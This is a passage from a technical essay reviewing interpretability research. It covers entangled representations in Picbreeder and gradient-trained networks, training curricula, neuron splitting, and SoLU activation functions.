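When researchers added a necktie to a face, a moustache also appeared. The fitted necktie direction could have contained a moustache component from the start, so this result does not prove that the network merged the two concepts. Refitting the directions on faces that show every combination of the concepts in equal numbers would be a fairer test.

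The objection applies less to the grid results. Uselis and colleagues measured linearity on equal numbers of images from every cell, so colour and shape were uncorrelated in that data even when they had been correlated in training. Their accuracy tests used known labels on held-out combinations and did not depend on the angle between fitted directions. The estimates for CLIP and DINOv2 are less reliable because they used only two combinations per value, so a poor score could come from errors in the estimated vectors or from the model itself.

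Correlated labels do not explain the multi-task results either, because Johnston and Fusi drew their variables independently, and both they and Vafidis and colleagues tested decoders outside the range used to fit them. The forgetting experiments avoid the problem because Wu and colleagues measured which facts the models could still complete. In diffusion models, the damage to related concepts is visible in the pictures even if the overlap estimates are inaccurate, but it cannot be attributed to co-occurrence without changing the training data.

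## The order in which a network learns

A network can be trained on simple patterns before complicated ones, or on everything at once, and what it learns first may affect how it stores the rest. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, after comparing pairs of networks that draw the same picture. One network in each pair evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the other by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting all the weights to lower the loss. The neurons in the two networks looked very different.

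### Networks that each draw one picture

A Picbreeder network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's two coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every input in the frame. Colouring each pixel by the activation of one hidden neuron similarly maps what that neuron computes. Researchers can inspect the whole computation this way, which is impossible for a language model.

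The neurons apply several functions, including sine and the bell-shaped Gaussian, which make regular patterns easy to build. The Gaussian of x has the same value at x and −x, so a neuron that computes it has a mirror-symmetric map, as does every later neuron that depends on horizontal position only through that one.

Picbreeder showed visitors 15 pictures at a time, each generated by a neural network. Visitors picked one or more, and the site bred the next 15 by combining the chosen pictures' networks and making random changes to the weights, neurons and connections. The networks started small and grew over many generations. Visitors could publish a picture for others to develop further, and they did not need a goal. For example, someone trying to breed a picture of an egg could switch to a teapot if one appeared.

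Evolved networks have irregular wiring, with connections that skip several layers. When Kumar and colleagues gave the skull's wiring random weights and applied gradient descent, all three runs got stuck and failed to reproduce the skull. They therefore converted each evolved network into an ordinary layered one. They placed every neuron in a layer after the neurons it depends on, and where a connection skipped layers, they added neurons that pass the value along unchanged. The converted network performs the same computation, but it also includes many connections that the evolved network lacked, with their weights set to zero.

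For the comparison, they kept this layered architecture, replaced its weights with random ones and trained the network for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels. Gradient descent could now easily reproduce the skull and the two other pictures they tried, a butterfly and an apple.

### Fractured and unified representations

In the evolved skull network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the output. Some neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, and others to its eyes, nose or mouth. The network has only 24 distinct activation maps, and the rest are copies that carry a value forward. In the trained network, irregular patches and fine ripples fill the hidden layers, and the symmetry appears only in the output image.

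Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept with several separate mechanisms, such as one for each side of the face. "Entangled" means that mechanisms for different concepts affect one another, so changing a person's hair colour might also change the trees in the background. A unified factored representation has one mechanism per concept and keeps independent concepts separate. They hypothesise that conventional training, with a fixed architecture and a single fixed objective, tends to produce fractured entangled representations, perhaps in large models too.

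This entanglement lies in how the network computes features, so it is closer to shared circuits than to overlapping feature directions. A linear probe might read every feature perfectly even from a network that computes the two halves of a face separately.

Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time in each network and redrew the picture, a procedure they call a weight sweep. In the evolved skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained skull distorted it and broke its symmetry. In the trained apple, weights that changed the size of the fruit also changed the stem. The paper illustrates the best sweeps from both kinds of network, but Kumar and colleagues also published the full set.

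A rotation could explain the disorder, since it can make neurons polysemantic without any interference between features. To check this, Kumar and colleagues applied PCA to each layer of the trained skull network and drew the components in place of the neurons. The components looked slightly more orderly, but nothing like the evolved network's neurons. They also varied groups of weights along random directions, so that the choice of axes no longer mattered. Only the evolved network still changed in an orderly way. The unusual mixture of activation functions did not cause the problem either, because networks with only ReLU neurons were also fractured.

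The comparison nearly meets the condition of equal loss, because both networks draw almost the same picture. However, the choice of target favoured the evolved networks. Each picture was the output of a compact network, so a compact and regular solution was certain to exist, which may not be true for a photograph.

### Many differences between two procedures

Kumar and colleagues focus most on the order of learning. Among the skull's ancestors, left–right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations. A face with eyes and a mouth came next, before anything resembled a skull. Later networks inherited these regularities. Gradient descent worked on every part of the skull from the start, and its loss did not reward finding the symmetry first. A language model that trains on arithmetic and calculus at once might have a similar problem. It needs some arithmetic for calculus before its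 general arithmetic is reliable, so it may develop a second version of arithmetic.

But the two procedures differ in much more than order:

| | Picbreeder | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Whatever visitors found interesting | One fixed picture |
| Path | Symmetry, then a face, then a skull | The whole skull from the first step |
| Size during learning | Starts small and grows | Fixed |
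| Wiring | Sparse and irregular | Every neuron connected to the whole next layer |
| Changes to weights | Random, kept if people liked the result | Calculated to reduce the error |
| Feedback | Human taste | Squared error in the pixels' colours |

The last row matters because people tend to like symmetry, so visitors may have rewarded it directly. This would have given the evolved networks information that the trained ones never received.

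Kumar and colleagues discuss several of these differences, along with the amount of data, as possible causes. They also cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm with a Picbreeder picture as its fixed goal and no human choosing. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that evolution and gradual growth are not enough alone, and that aiming at a fixed target contributes to fracture. However, network size is only an indirect sign of fracture.

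Evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong in all three. Its successor, GPT-4, did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 could still use separate mechanisms that all happen to work, just as the trained skull network gets every pixel right. Correct answers therefore can't show whether GPT-4 uses shared or separate mechanisms.

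### Do wiring and depth explain the difference?

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They argue that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions only in networks with suitable wiring and the right number of layers.

They first took a converted Picbreeder network and kept the weights equal to 0 or 1, which record which connections exist and which neurons only pass values along. They randomised the other weights and trained the network with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent. With suitable settings, many of the hidden neurons became symmetric. The result was fragile and never matched the original, but it was better than the disorder in fully connected networks. Kumar and colleagues had retrained the skull's wiring in unconverted form and could not even reproduce the skull, so success seems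 to depend heavily on details of the set-up.

This experiment doesn't rule out order as the deeper cause, because retraining removes the evolved weights but keeps the evolved wiring. That wiring may still include connections that built the early symmetry.

A second experiment did without the evolved wiring. Do and colleagues trained a densely connected network and then removed neurons that duplicated one another, a method they call similarity-based pruning. For each pair of neurons in a layer, they compared the two activation maps fₖ and fⱼ:

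similarity = (fₖ · fⱼ) / (‖fₖ‖ ‖fⱼ‖)

The pruning method matches each neuron with the one most similar to it. If their similarity exceeds one divided by the number of active neurons in the layer, it removes one of the two at random, then trains the remaining network further and repeats the process. With 20 active neurons, the threshold is 0.05, so the method treats neurons as duplicates even when their maps are only slightly alike.

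Pruning reduced the skull network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the surviving neurons showed clearer shapes and more symmetry. Three standard pruning methods left a similar number of weights but did not produce this structure, so which connections remain matters as well as how many. The same is true of attempts to make language models sparse. The pruned networks also had less overlap between neurons' maps, but this is weak confirmation because the method deletes neurons with overlapping maps.

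#### The scores and their judge

Do and colleagues turned the weight sweep into a score to measure these differences. They changed each non-zero weight by 0.5, redrew the picture and used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to compare it with the original. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. They also compared Adam with Muon, an optimiser that makes the components of each weight update more nearly perpendicular.

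| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard pruning methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity-based pruning with Adam | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity-based pruning with Muon | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| The same, with Muon making updates more exactly perpendicular | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Original Picbreeder networks | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The best version of Muon scored three to four times as high as Adam, but it also reached a lower training loss. Do and colleagues attribute the better organisation to the better fit. But a good fit can't be enough, because Kumar and colleagues' fractured networks also drew nearly perfect pictures. Even the best pruned networks scored only 29% to 42% as high as the originals, so much of the difference remains unexplained.

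All of these numbers depend on an ambiguous test. According to the paper's main text, a weight passes if the judge answers "yes", meaning that the picture still shows the same object. But the prompt in the appendix asks whether the picture has changed in a meaningful way, so "yes" there means nearly the opposite. If a weight passes when nothing important changes, a weight with no effect passes, while one that neatly opens the skull's mouth may fail, although Kumar and colleagues count such a weight as a sign of good organisation. If it passes when something meaningful changes, a weight that destroys the skull might pass. Do and colleagues note that the scores match their own inspection of the networks, which supports the ranking more than the exact values.

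#### How narrow is the right depth?

Do and colleagues kept the pruning method fixed and varied the depth from three layers below a reference value to three above it. The score peaked at a different depth for each picture. For the skull, the best depth was 12 layers, and they report that the organised structure disappeared completely at 11 and 13.

They propose predicting the best depth from how well the picture compresses as a PNG file, since a complicated picture should need more steps to build. The best depth did tend to rise with complexity. But they allow a margin of six layers on either side of the prediction, and a change of one layer was enough to destroy the structure in the skull network. The prediction can therefore only narrow the search for the best depth.

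Their theoretical argument is based on counting solutions. Suppose the target picture consists of P simple parts, which the network must combine in pairs. This takes at least log₂(P + 1) layers, rounded up. Extra width or depth creates many more ways to fit the picture with duplicated and mixed parts than with separate ones, so organised solutions become a smaller share of all good fits. According to the paper's table, that share is at most about 5% for two parts and 0.3% for three, even in a network of the ideal size. But the strongest part of the explanation for why gradient descent finds organised solutions assumes that the share approaches 100% at that size, which contradicts the table.

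Some experimental support comes from a simpler task, in which networks had to add three striped patterns. Do and colleagues counted how many of ten runs ended with neurons devoted mainly to single patterns. The number was highest at the predicted width of six neurons and fell as the networks became wider. The best depth was less sharply defined than the theory predicts, with good results over a range of about three depths.

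The method worked to some extent on pictures from outside Picbreeder, including a car and a cat, and less well on a butterfly against a natural background. It failed when one network had to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, with an extra input to select the picture. Kumar and colleagues discuss the hope that more data might unify a fractured network. They had in mind many different skulls, which would all share the same symmetry and might make it worthwhile to represent that symmetry once. Three pictures with less in common are a harder test, so the failure does not settle whether more data would help.

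### Training for regular neurons

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who helped to propose the hypothesis, have since worked on a way to keep gradient descent and still obtain more regular neurons. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, introduce the "unified factored organizer", a second network that influences the first one during training. It is an autoencoder that tries to compress the activation map of each neuron into just two numbers and then rebuild it. The first network learns to lower a combined loss:

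total loss = error in the picture + λ × error in rebuilding the activation maps

A symmetric or otherwise regular map is easier to rebuild, so the second term favours neurons with regular maps. Each map is shifted and scaled to mean zero and variance one before compression, so the network cannot lower the penalty by making all its activations small. The weight λ is zero for the first 1,000 steps so that the network can begin to learn the picture, then rises to 0.1 by step 5,000.

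The organiser also learns, but only from the quarter of each map that it already rebuilds best. If it learned from the whole map, it might adapt to the irregular parts and stop penalising them. In another version, the organiser compresses the activations of a whole layer at one pixel instead of one neuron's activations at every pixel.

Sheppard and colleagues tested both versions on the butterfly, using the same layered architecture as the Picbreeder comparison. Ordinary training again produced irregular neurons. With an organiser, more of the neurons were symmetric, and many showed the main shape of the butterfly. The evidence is visual, and the quality of the results varied with the random seed. The networks trained with an organiser also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

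These results weaken the case that good organisation requires an open-ended search or a particular sequence of targets. With the same picture and architecture, adding a term to the loss was enough to change the neurons. Sheppard and colleagues describe the organiser as pulling training onto a better path. But it also changes which final network has the lowest total loss, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of changing the path from the effect of changing that minimum.

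One test used grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but solves new ones much later. Small transformers learned division modulo 97 from half of the possible problems. With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. Adding the best organiser cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the organiser cut the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs with it did not reach 99% within the limit.

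Organisers with random, unchanging weights also helped in some versions. One cut the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from forcing activations through a narrow bottleneck, which requires no learned representation of regularity. Faster generalisation is useful, but it does not measure how far concepts or tasks share mechanisms.

### Changing only the mix of tasks

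None of the picture experiments isolates the effect of order. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) come much closer in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, because they kept the architecture and optimiser fixed and varied how the mix of training tasks changed over time. Such a planned order is called a curriculum.

Researchers trained small two-layer transformers on two copying tasks. Each input contains four strings of five symbols, each followed by an answer, and then a fifth string without one. The answer is the string's first symbol in the copy-first task ("k" for "kqzbn") and its last symbol in the copy-last task ("q" for "oebmq"). The network has to work out which rule applies from the four examples alone.

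In the balanced condition, each task made up half of the data throughout. In the shifting condition, the mix started at 90% copy-last and 10% copy-first and moved gradually to half and half. All 100 networks trained on the shifting mix reached at least 90% accuracy on new examples of both tasks, compared with only 22 of the 100 balanced networks. The other 78 kept improving on the training data, but on new strings they never did better than guessing between the first and last symbols.

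The difference persisted when Bruijns and colleagues generated new training sequences for every pass instead of repeating the same 20,000. With the shifting mix, 19 of 20 networks succeeded, while none of the 20 balanced networks did. Starting with copy-first worked as well as starting with copy-last. Balanced networks also generalised consistently at a few other training settings, so a balanced mix makes generalisation harder here but does not always prevent it.

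#### Separate and shared circuits

To compare the circuits fairly, Bruijns and colleagues examined only networks that had learned both tasks. They first replaced the output of the second layer's attention block with its average value. In the balanced networks, accuracy fell to 52% on copy-first and 43% on copy-last, roughly what guessing between the two symbols would give. In the networks trained with the shifting mix, accuracy fell to 2% on copy-first but stayed at 99% on copy-last. Balanced training had therefore made both tasks depend on this block, while the shifting mix had made only copy-first depend on it.

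They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They changed the answers in the four examples to follow the other rule, which made the network give that rule's answer. Next they restored one component's activations from the original run and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned. The two important components were the second layer's attention keys, which help determine which earlier positions the attention block reads from, and the input to that layer's MLP block.

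| Training mix | Restored component | Copy-first accuracy recovered | Copy-last accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Attention keys | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Balanced | MLP input | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Shifting | Attention keys | 81.2% | 39.0% |
| Shifting | MLP input | 54.9% | 89.3% |

With balanced training, the networks performed both tasks through attention alone. With the shifting mix, copy-first relied mainly on attention and copy-last on the MLP block, although each could partly use the other route. The degree of separation varied between networks, with standard deviations of 21 to 37 percentage points in the lower half of the table. The directions in which the networks represented the two tasks were almost the same after balanced training and close to perpendicular after the shifting mix.

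Balanced combinations helped image networks to separate colour from shape, whereas balanced data gave the more entangled circuits in this experiment. The two experiments balance different things. In the image grids, missing combinations made it impossible to tell colour from shape. Here every sequence belongs to exactly one task, so the data distinguish the tasks in both conditions. The conditions differ in whether the network learns the tasks together or one after the other. The balanced networks that succeeded learned both at about the same time, using one mechanism. With the shifting mix, networks learned copy-last before copy-first, partly through different components.

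Sharing a mechanism is not always a fault. Both tasks require the network to find a position in the string and copy the symbol at that position. A single circuit that does this for either end is arguably a unified solution in Kumar and colleagues' sense, and separate circuits could then count as slightly fractured. Which is better depends on what someone wants to do with the network afterwards.

#### Refusing one task without refusing the other

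Separate circuits are better if only one task should change. Bruijns and colleagues trained the finished networks further to answer one task with a special refusal symbol and continue to solve the other. The refused task made up 90% of the new data and the other 10%.

All the networks learned to refuse. Those trained on the shifting mix rarely refused the wrong task, but those trained on the balanced mix often did early on, before their accuracy on that task recovered. Patching showed that refusal used the components that had been most important for the original tasks, so a circuit that served both tasks spread the refusal from one to the other.

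Across many training settings, two-layer networks with more specialised components refused the wrong task less often (correlation −0.70). The few balanced networks that developed specialised components also made this error less often, which suggests that the components matter more than the curriculum that produced them. In four-layer networks the correlation was only −0.21, so the link may weaken as networks grow.

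#### Is it order or frequency?

The shifting mix changes how much of each task the networks receive, as well as when they receive it. Over its 120 passes through the data, about two thirds of the examples are copy-last, compared with half in the balanced condition.

Bruijns and colleagues also trained five networks on a constant mix of 15% one task and 85% the other. All five learned both tasks, though more slowly, and like the networks trained on a changing mix, they refused the wrong task less often than balanced networks. Order may still be part of the explanation, because a network usually learns a common task before a rare one, but the order would then come from the frequencies rather than a schedule. Unequal amounts of each task in the training data could therefore have some of the same effect as a curriculum.

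### Early exposure to rules

A second experiment by Bruijns and colleagues controlled for the total amount of each kind of data. Four-layer transformers learned an artificial language of short personal profiles, such as "This person is named Bob, lives in Paris, speaks French". Five rules linked the details. One required everyone named Alice to be a builder. Some training sentences followed the rules and others broke them.

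For the first 800 passes, a constant 40% of the sentences in the balanced condition broke the rules. In the shifting condition, the share rose from 5% to 80%, with the same average. Both groups then received 200 more passes with no rule-breaking sentences. These last passes were a simple model of the fine-tuning that developers use to make a language model behave as they want.

The fine-tuned networks in both groups almost never broke the rules when they wrote sentences freely. But when Bruijns and colleagues gave them the beginning of a sentence that triggered a rule, the networks that had at first received mostly rule-following sentences assigned a clearly lower probability to a completion that broke it. This advantage persisted with up to 40 rules and with larger datasets.

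Reversing the schedule gives the strongest evidence that order matters. Just before fine-tuning, networks that had started with 80% rule-breaking sentences and ended with 5% broke fewer rules than networks with the opposite schedule, as their recent data would suggest. After fine-tuning, they broke more rules, doing about as badly as networks that had received 80% throughout. The networks that had started with 5% did about as well as those that had received 5% throughout. Later data did not undo the effect of the early data. Unlike in the copying tasks, it also mattered which kind of data came first.

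In the networks that started with clean data, following a rule depended more on attention in the first layer, from the word to be predicted back to the word that triggered the rule. Blocking that link did more damage in these networks than in the balanced ones, which spread rule-following over more layers. This shows that the rule-following mechanism was more concentrated, but not that the rules had separate circuits, so the result bears less directly on entanglement.

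### When a curriculum does harm

Starting with a narrow set of data can also backfire. In one experiment, researchers trained a small autoencoder to reproduce colours and used extra loss terms to arrange its bottleneck by hue, saturation and brightness. They began with six primary and secondary colours, which they expected to provide a framework for the rest, then added the other hues, and finally darker and paler shades. About a quarter of the runs ended with a crumpled colour wheel with its colours out of order, and new shades could badly distort the arrangement unless the researchers introduced them gently.

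When the network trained on all the colours from the start, they consistently formed a smooth sphere without crumpling. The researchers had also changed how they applied the extra loss terms, so the curriculum may not account for all of the improvement. But the crumpling began in the first phase, when six examples gave the network very little information about how to use its capacity.

The results may conflict because the rarer copying task always made up at least 10% of the training mix, so training always favoured keeping some capacity for it. The colour network trained only on its six examples until it had organised them. This explanation is a guess, and the two experiments also measured different things. The colour experiment examined the geometry of the colours, while Bruijns and colleagues looked mainly at which components each task used.

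### What order can account for

The order of training can have lasting effects on a small transformer. The clearest evidence comes from the language experiment, where reversing the schedule worsened the result even though the total data, architecture and optimiser were the same. The copying experiments showed that learning tasks one after another can give them more separate circuits, though unequal task frequencies can have a similar effect. Bruijns and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far these effects carry over to larger models, which have to learn a wider range of tasks. Their experiments also provide little evidence about superposition, because they did not test whether a curriculum lets a network pack more features into a bottleneck with less interference.

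Learning order is still a plausible cause of the regularity in the Picbreeder networks, but the original comparison cannot isolate its effect. Pruning and the organiser both produced more regular neurons without retracing the evolutionary path, so that path is not the only way to get them. A more direct test would use gradient descent to train one layered network on the skull's ancestors in their original order and another on the same pictures in random order, then train both on the skull. If only the first network became symmetric inside, the cause would be the order of the pictures rather than the human breeders, the evolved wiring or the method of changing the weights.

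## Layer width and activation functions

Changing the training data or its order does not change the number of neurons in a network. If features share neurons because there are too few for each feature to have its own, a wider layer should separate them, and better data can only partly help.

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that when features are rare, superposition lets a network approximately imitate a larger one in which each feature has its own neuron. The paper also argues that activation functions such as the ReLU somewhat favour features that line up with neurons, but that the benefit of packing more features into the layer can outweigh this effect.

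Two remedies follow from this argument. One is to widen the layer, which works only if the layer really has too few neurons, this shortage causes features to share them, and training uses the extra neurons to keep features apart. The other is to change the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output, to one that penalises sharing more heavily. If sharing was lowering the loss, this change should make the network less accurate.

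### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Widening a layer normally adds weights as well as neurons, so either could explain an improvement. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of adding neurons in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. They split each neuron in a trained network into α neurons, dividing its incoming weights among them so that no two shared an input. A neuron with 32 inputs might become two neurons with 16 inputs each. Splitting adds outgoing weights, so the method removes the smallest weights until the network has as many non-zero weights as before. They then trained the split network and the original for the same additional time.

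The first task grouped true-or-false variables into clauses of four. The correct answer was "yes" if all four variables in at least one clause were true, so each clause acted as a feature. With eight neurons and eight clauses, the original network reached 78.7% accuracy. Doubling the number of neurons raised this to 99.4% when each clause's variables stayed together, and to 88.7% when the variables were divided at random.

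In the original network, every neuron receives every variable, so it can mix any two clauses. After a random split, a neuron can fully mix two clauses of k variables each only if it receives all 2k variables. Kong and colleagues calculate that splitting into α copies reduces the expected number of these collisions to about 1/α^(2k−1) of its original value, or 1/128 for two copies and four-variable clauses.

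Random splitting also has a drawback, because a neuron can detect a clause by itself only if it receives all four of the clause's variables. When 32 variables are divided at random into halves, a given clause has about a 10% chance of staying whole. With eight original neurons, about 43% of clauses would be split in all eight, which probably explains part of the gap between 88.7% and 99.4%.

Kong and colleagues also measured each clause's share of a dimension, Cᵢ, whose total cannot exceed the number of neurons.

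| Clauses | Total share in the original eight neurons | After splitting by clause | After random splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 32 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 13.8 |

With 32 clauses, the original network used almost all of its eight dimensions, which is consistent with a shortage of dimensions. It used only half of them when there were eight clauses, although one neuron per clause would have been enough. Splitting still helped in that case, because it led training to a separation that was already possible at the original width.

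The average cosine between neurons' weights also fell, from 0.29 to 0.15 for eight clauses split by clause. This is weaker evidence, because two copies that share no inputs have a cosine of zero as soon as they are split.

### The same method on images

For a more realistic test, Kong and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise 100 kinds of object from the activations of CLIP, whose weights they kept fixed. They also tried a control that had the same numbers of copies and non-zero weights but let the copies of a neuron share inputs.

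| Neurons before splitting | Original accuracy (%) | Split, no shared inputs (%) | Split, shared inputs allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.1 |

The benefit of splitting almost disappeared in wide layers. It was also larger when the network had to distinguish more kinds of object. With ten neurons, splitting added less than one percentage point when there were 40 kinds and about six when there were 100. A shortage of neurons would produce both patterns.

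Kong and colleagues attribute the improvement to keeping the copies' inputs separate, not to widening alone. Their control, in which the copies shared inputs, only partly supports this. With four or eight neurons, where splitting helped most, the control achieved most or all of the same gain. Separate inputs turned a loss into a gain only in wider layers, where the gain was below one point. Grouping inputs by apparent feature did no better than dividing them at random, so Kong and colleagues suspect their grouping method did not find the true features.

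In one of the most striking results, splitting four neurons raised accuracy from 1% to 27% in a network that learned its own image features. However, the original network did no better than guessing among 100 classes, so it had failed to learn, and the improvement may not be due to reduced interference.

The method keeps the number of non-zero weights fixed, but the extra neurons need more memory for activations, and any speed gain depends on hardware that handles sparse weights well. The accuracy gain is moderate. Splitting 32 neurons into four copies each matched an ordinary network with about 1.2 times as many weights. With a five-layer classifier on the full 1,000-class ImageNet collection, accuracy rose from 13.0% to 13.9% at a width of six and from 46.9% to 47.0% at a width of 16. Kong and colleagues have not tested transformers. Their method also makes connections sparser as it adds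 neurons, and weight-sparse transformers take this sparsity much further.

### Enough neurons, but different solutions

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested whether training uses spare neurons to separate features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, they generated 512 features, with an average of eight active, and compressed them into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix. A network with one layer of ReLU neurons had to recover the original features. The researchers could vary the number of neurons without changing the input or the output.

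They scored each neuron by turning on one feature at a time and recording its activation:

score = largest activation for any feature / sum of activations over all features

A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to four features scores 0.25. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

With 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, the networks reached the same loss at high and low learning rates. A high learning rate, which means large training steps, gave 503 of the 512 features one monosemantic neuron each and another five features two each. Low learning rates left many neurons polysemantic. Since the data, architecture and loss were the same, the extra neurons made the separation possible but did not ensure it. Lecomte and co-workers found much the same with random starting weights.

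The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which suppress weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1. At first no neuron responded to anything, so they slowly shrank the biases towards zero until learning could begin, and stopped shrinking them for the second half of training. Networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with a similar loss. On a harder task, recovering the absolute values of features that could be negative, the negative start worked only with a high learning rate or slower shrinking of the biases.

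Width still mattered. Adding neurons lowered the loss until there were about as many neurons as features. Beyond that point, it mostly increased the number of monosemantic neurons. The negative start changed the loss in a way that fits the shortage argument:

- With 16 to 128 neurons, the loss was indistinguishable from that of networks with an ordinary start.
- With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse.
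- With more than 512 neurons, they did slightly better.

Even the least entangled networks kept a group of neurons that responded to most features and mainly adjusted how confident the network was in its output. Their number roughly matched the number of dimensions in the compressed input (33 neurons for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128), so widening the layer that received this input did not remove them. The narrow input also limited how well the network could separate features. With 64 input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained once about 128 features, twice the number of dimensions, were active at a time.

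In this model, making a neuron monosemantic aligns a feature with that neuron and separates it from other features, but requires a larger layer. Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid the extra computation by giving each neuron a random subset of the possible connections. This raised the loss so much that ordinary layers had a lower loss for the same amount of computation. Kong and colleagues had more success with sparse connections, possibly because each of their clauses depended on only four inputs. In Jermyn and colleagues' experiment, compression spread every feature over all 64 inputs.

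### Making neurons compete

Elhage and colleagues tried to discourage sharing in language models without widening the layers. They replaced the usual activation function in the MLP blocks with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax, a positive fraction, and the fractions across the layer add up to 1. A neuron with a large input gets most of the total, which shrinks the outputs of the others. In a layer of eight neurons, suppose one feature puts the value 2 on a single neuron and another puts the value 1 on each of four. Both input vectors have length 2, but after SoLU the first has length 1.03 and the second only 0.37. A feature therefore keeps more of its strength when it is on one neuron than when it is spread across several.

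In a blinded test, people quickly found a clear explanation for 60% of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. The improvement was smaller in the largest models. The first version of SoLU also reduced performance to that of an ordinary model 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. Elhage and colleagues would expect this loss if superposition had been improving performance.

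They recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU. This operation subtracts the average activation and rescales the result to a standard size, which cancels much of the penalty on spread-out features. In the example above, both vectors have length 2.83 after normalisation, before any learned rescaling. The denominator of the softmax cancels completely, so the later layers receive the same values as they would from

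LayerNorm(x · exp(x))

People judged the neurons before the normalisation step, when features spread across neurons still had small activations. Elhage and colleagues suspect that normalisation lets superposition be "smuggled through" in these small activations, and they report evidence that SoLU makes some features easier to find while hiding others. Barez and colleagues give the same account in their 2026 survey, writing that the suppressed neurons remain polysemantic and that later normalisation can amplify them. They conclude that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive to compress information, and that constraints on the whole network may be necessary.

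The ratings therefore show that SoLU aligned more features with neurons, but not that it separated the features' directions. Alignment and separation can differ in ordinary models too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites work on language models in which a few polysemantic neurons together could identify a concept cleanly, although none could alone.

The essay *Interpretability isn't free* takes the hidden features as a hint that the core of the problem may be unsolvable. Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks suggest a less general conclusion, since their most readable solutions had no higher loss when there were enough neurons. But those networks had 512 known features, and nobody knows how wide a language model would have to be to have a neuron for each of its features. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU in their model, but it behaved so differently that they stopped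 without a clear result.

### SoLU as a test of image architectures

If SoLU suppresses shared features, the accuracy a network loses when SoLU is added might indicate how much the network relied on sharing. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*. They compared the building blocks of several small image networks inside the same overall design, and added SoLU with layer normalisation at the end of each block.

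The blocks apply two operations in different orders. One mixes the channels, which are the separate activation maps in a layer. The other, a depthwise convolution, detects spatial patterns within each channel. MobileNetV2 and V3 expand the number of channels before the depthwise convolution, while ConvNeXt expands it afterwards.

SoLU reduced the accuracy of the MobileNet blocks by nearly 50% and the accuracy of the ConvNeXt block by about 1%. Normalisation accounted for some of the difference. MobileNet normally uses batch normalisation, which relies on statistics from many images, and ConvNeXt uses layer normalisation. Giving the MobileNet block layer normalisation reduced its accuracy loss to 17%, while giving ConvNeXt batch normalisation increased its average accuracy loss to 6%. MobileNeXt, which like ConvNeXt applies a depthwise convolution before changing the number of channels, lost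 4% with layer normalisation. Hollard and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of the block matters more than the normalisation, and that the MobileNet blocks depend on interference.

Their direct measurements do not fit that conclusion well. In the ordinary MobileNetV3 network, most channels' activations were already close to perpendicular, and adding SoLU, which was supposed to prevent superposition, made them more similar. The ConvNeXt channels were also mostly perpendicular, although SoLU hardly affected that network. The accuracy loss measures how much SoLU harms a block, and superposition is only one possible reason for that harm. The direct measurements also concern overlap between channels, which is different from overlap between feature directions.

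Choosing a ConvNeXt-style block may have few practical drawbacks, and Hollard and colleagues argue that such designs work better in networks with fewer than 1.5 million weights. It is unclear whether they separate features better.

### Logic inside the layer

A more direct approach is to decide in advance what each neuron may compute. Oskin (2026) did this in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, which replaces part of each MLP block in a language model with logical units. A unit calculates two values between 0 and 1, A and B, from the layer's input and combines them in two ways:

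"A and B" = A · B, "A and not B" = A · (1 − B)

If A detects frequent words and B detects function words such as "the", the first output marks frequent function words and the second marks frequent words that are not function words.

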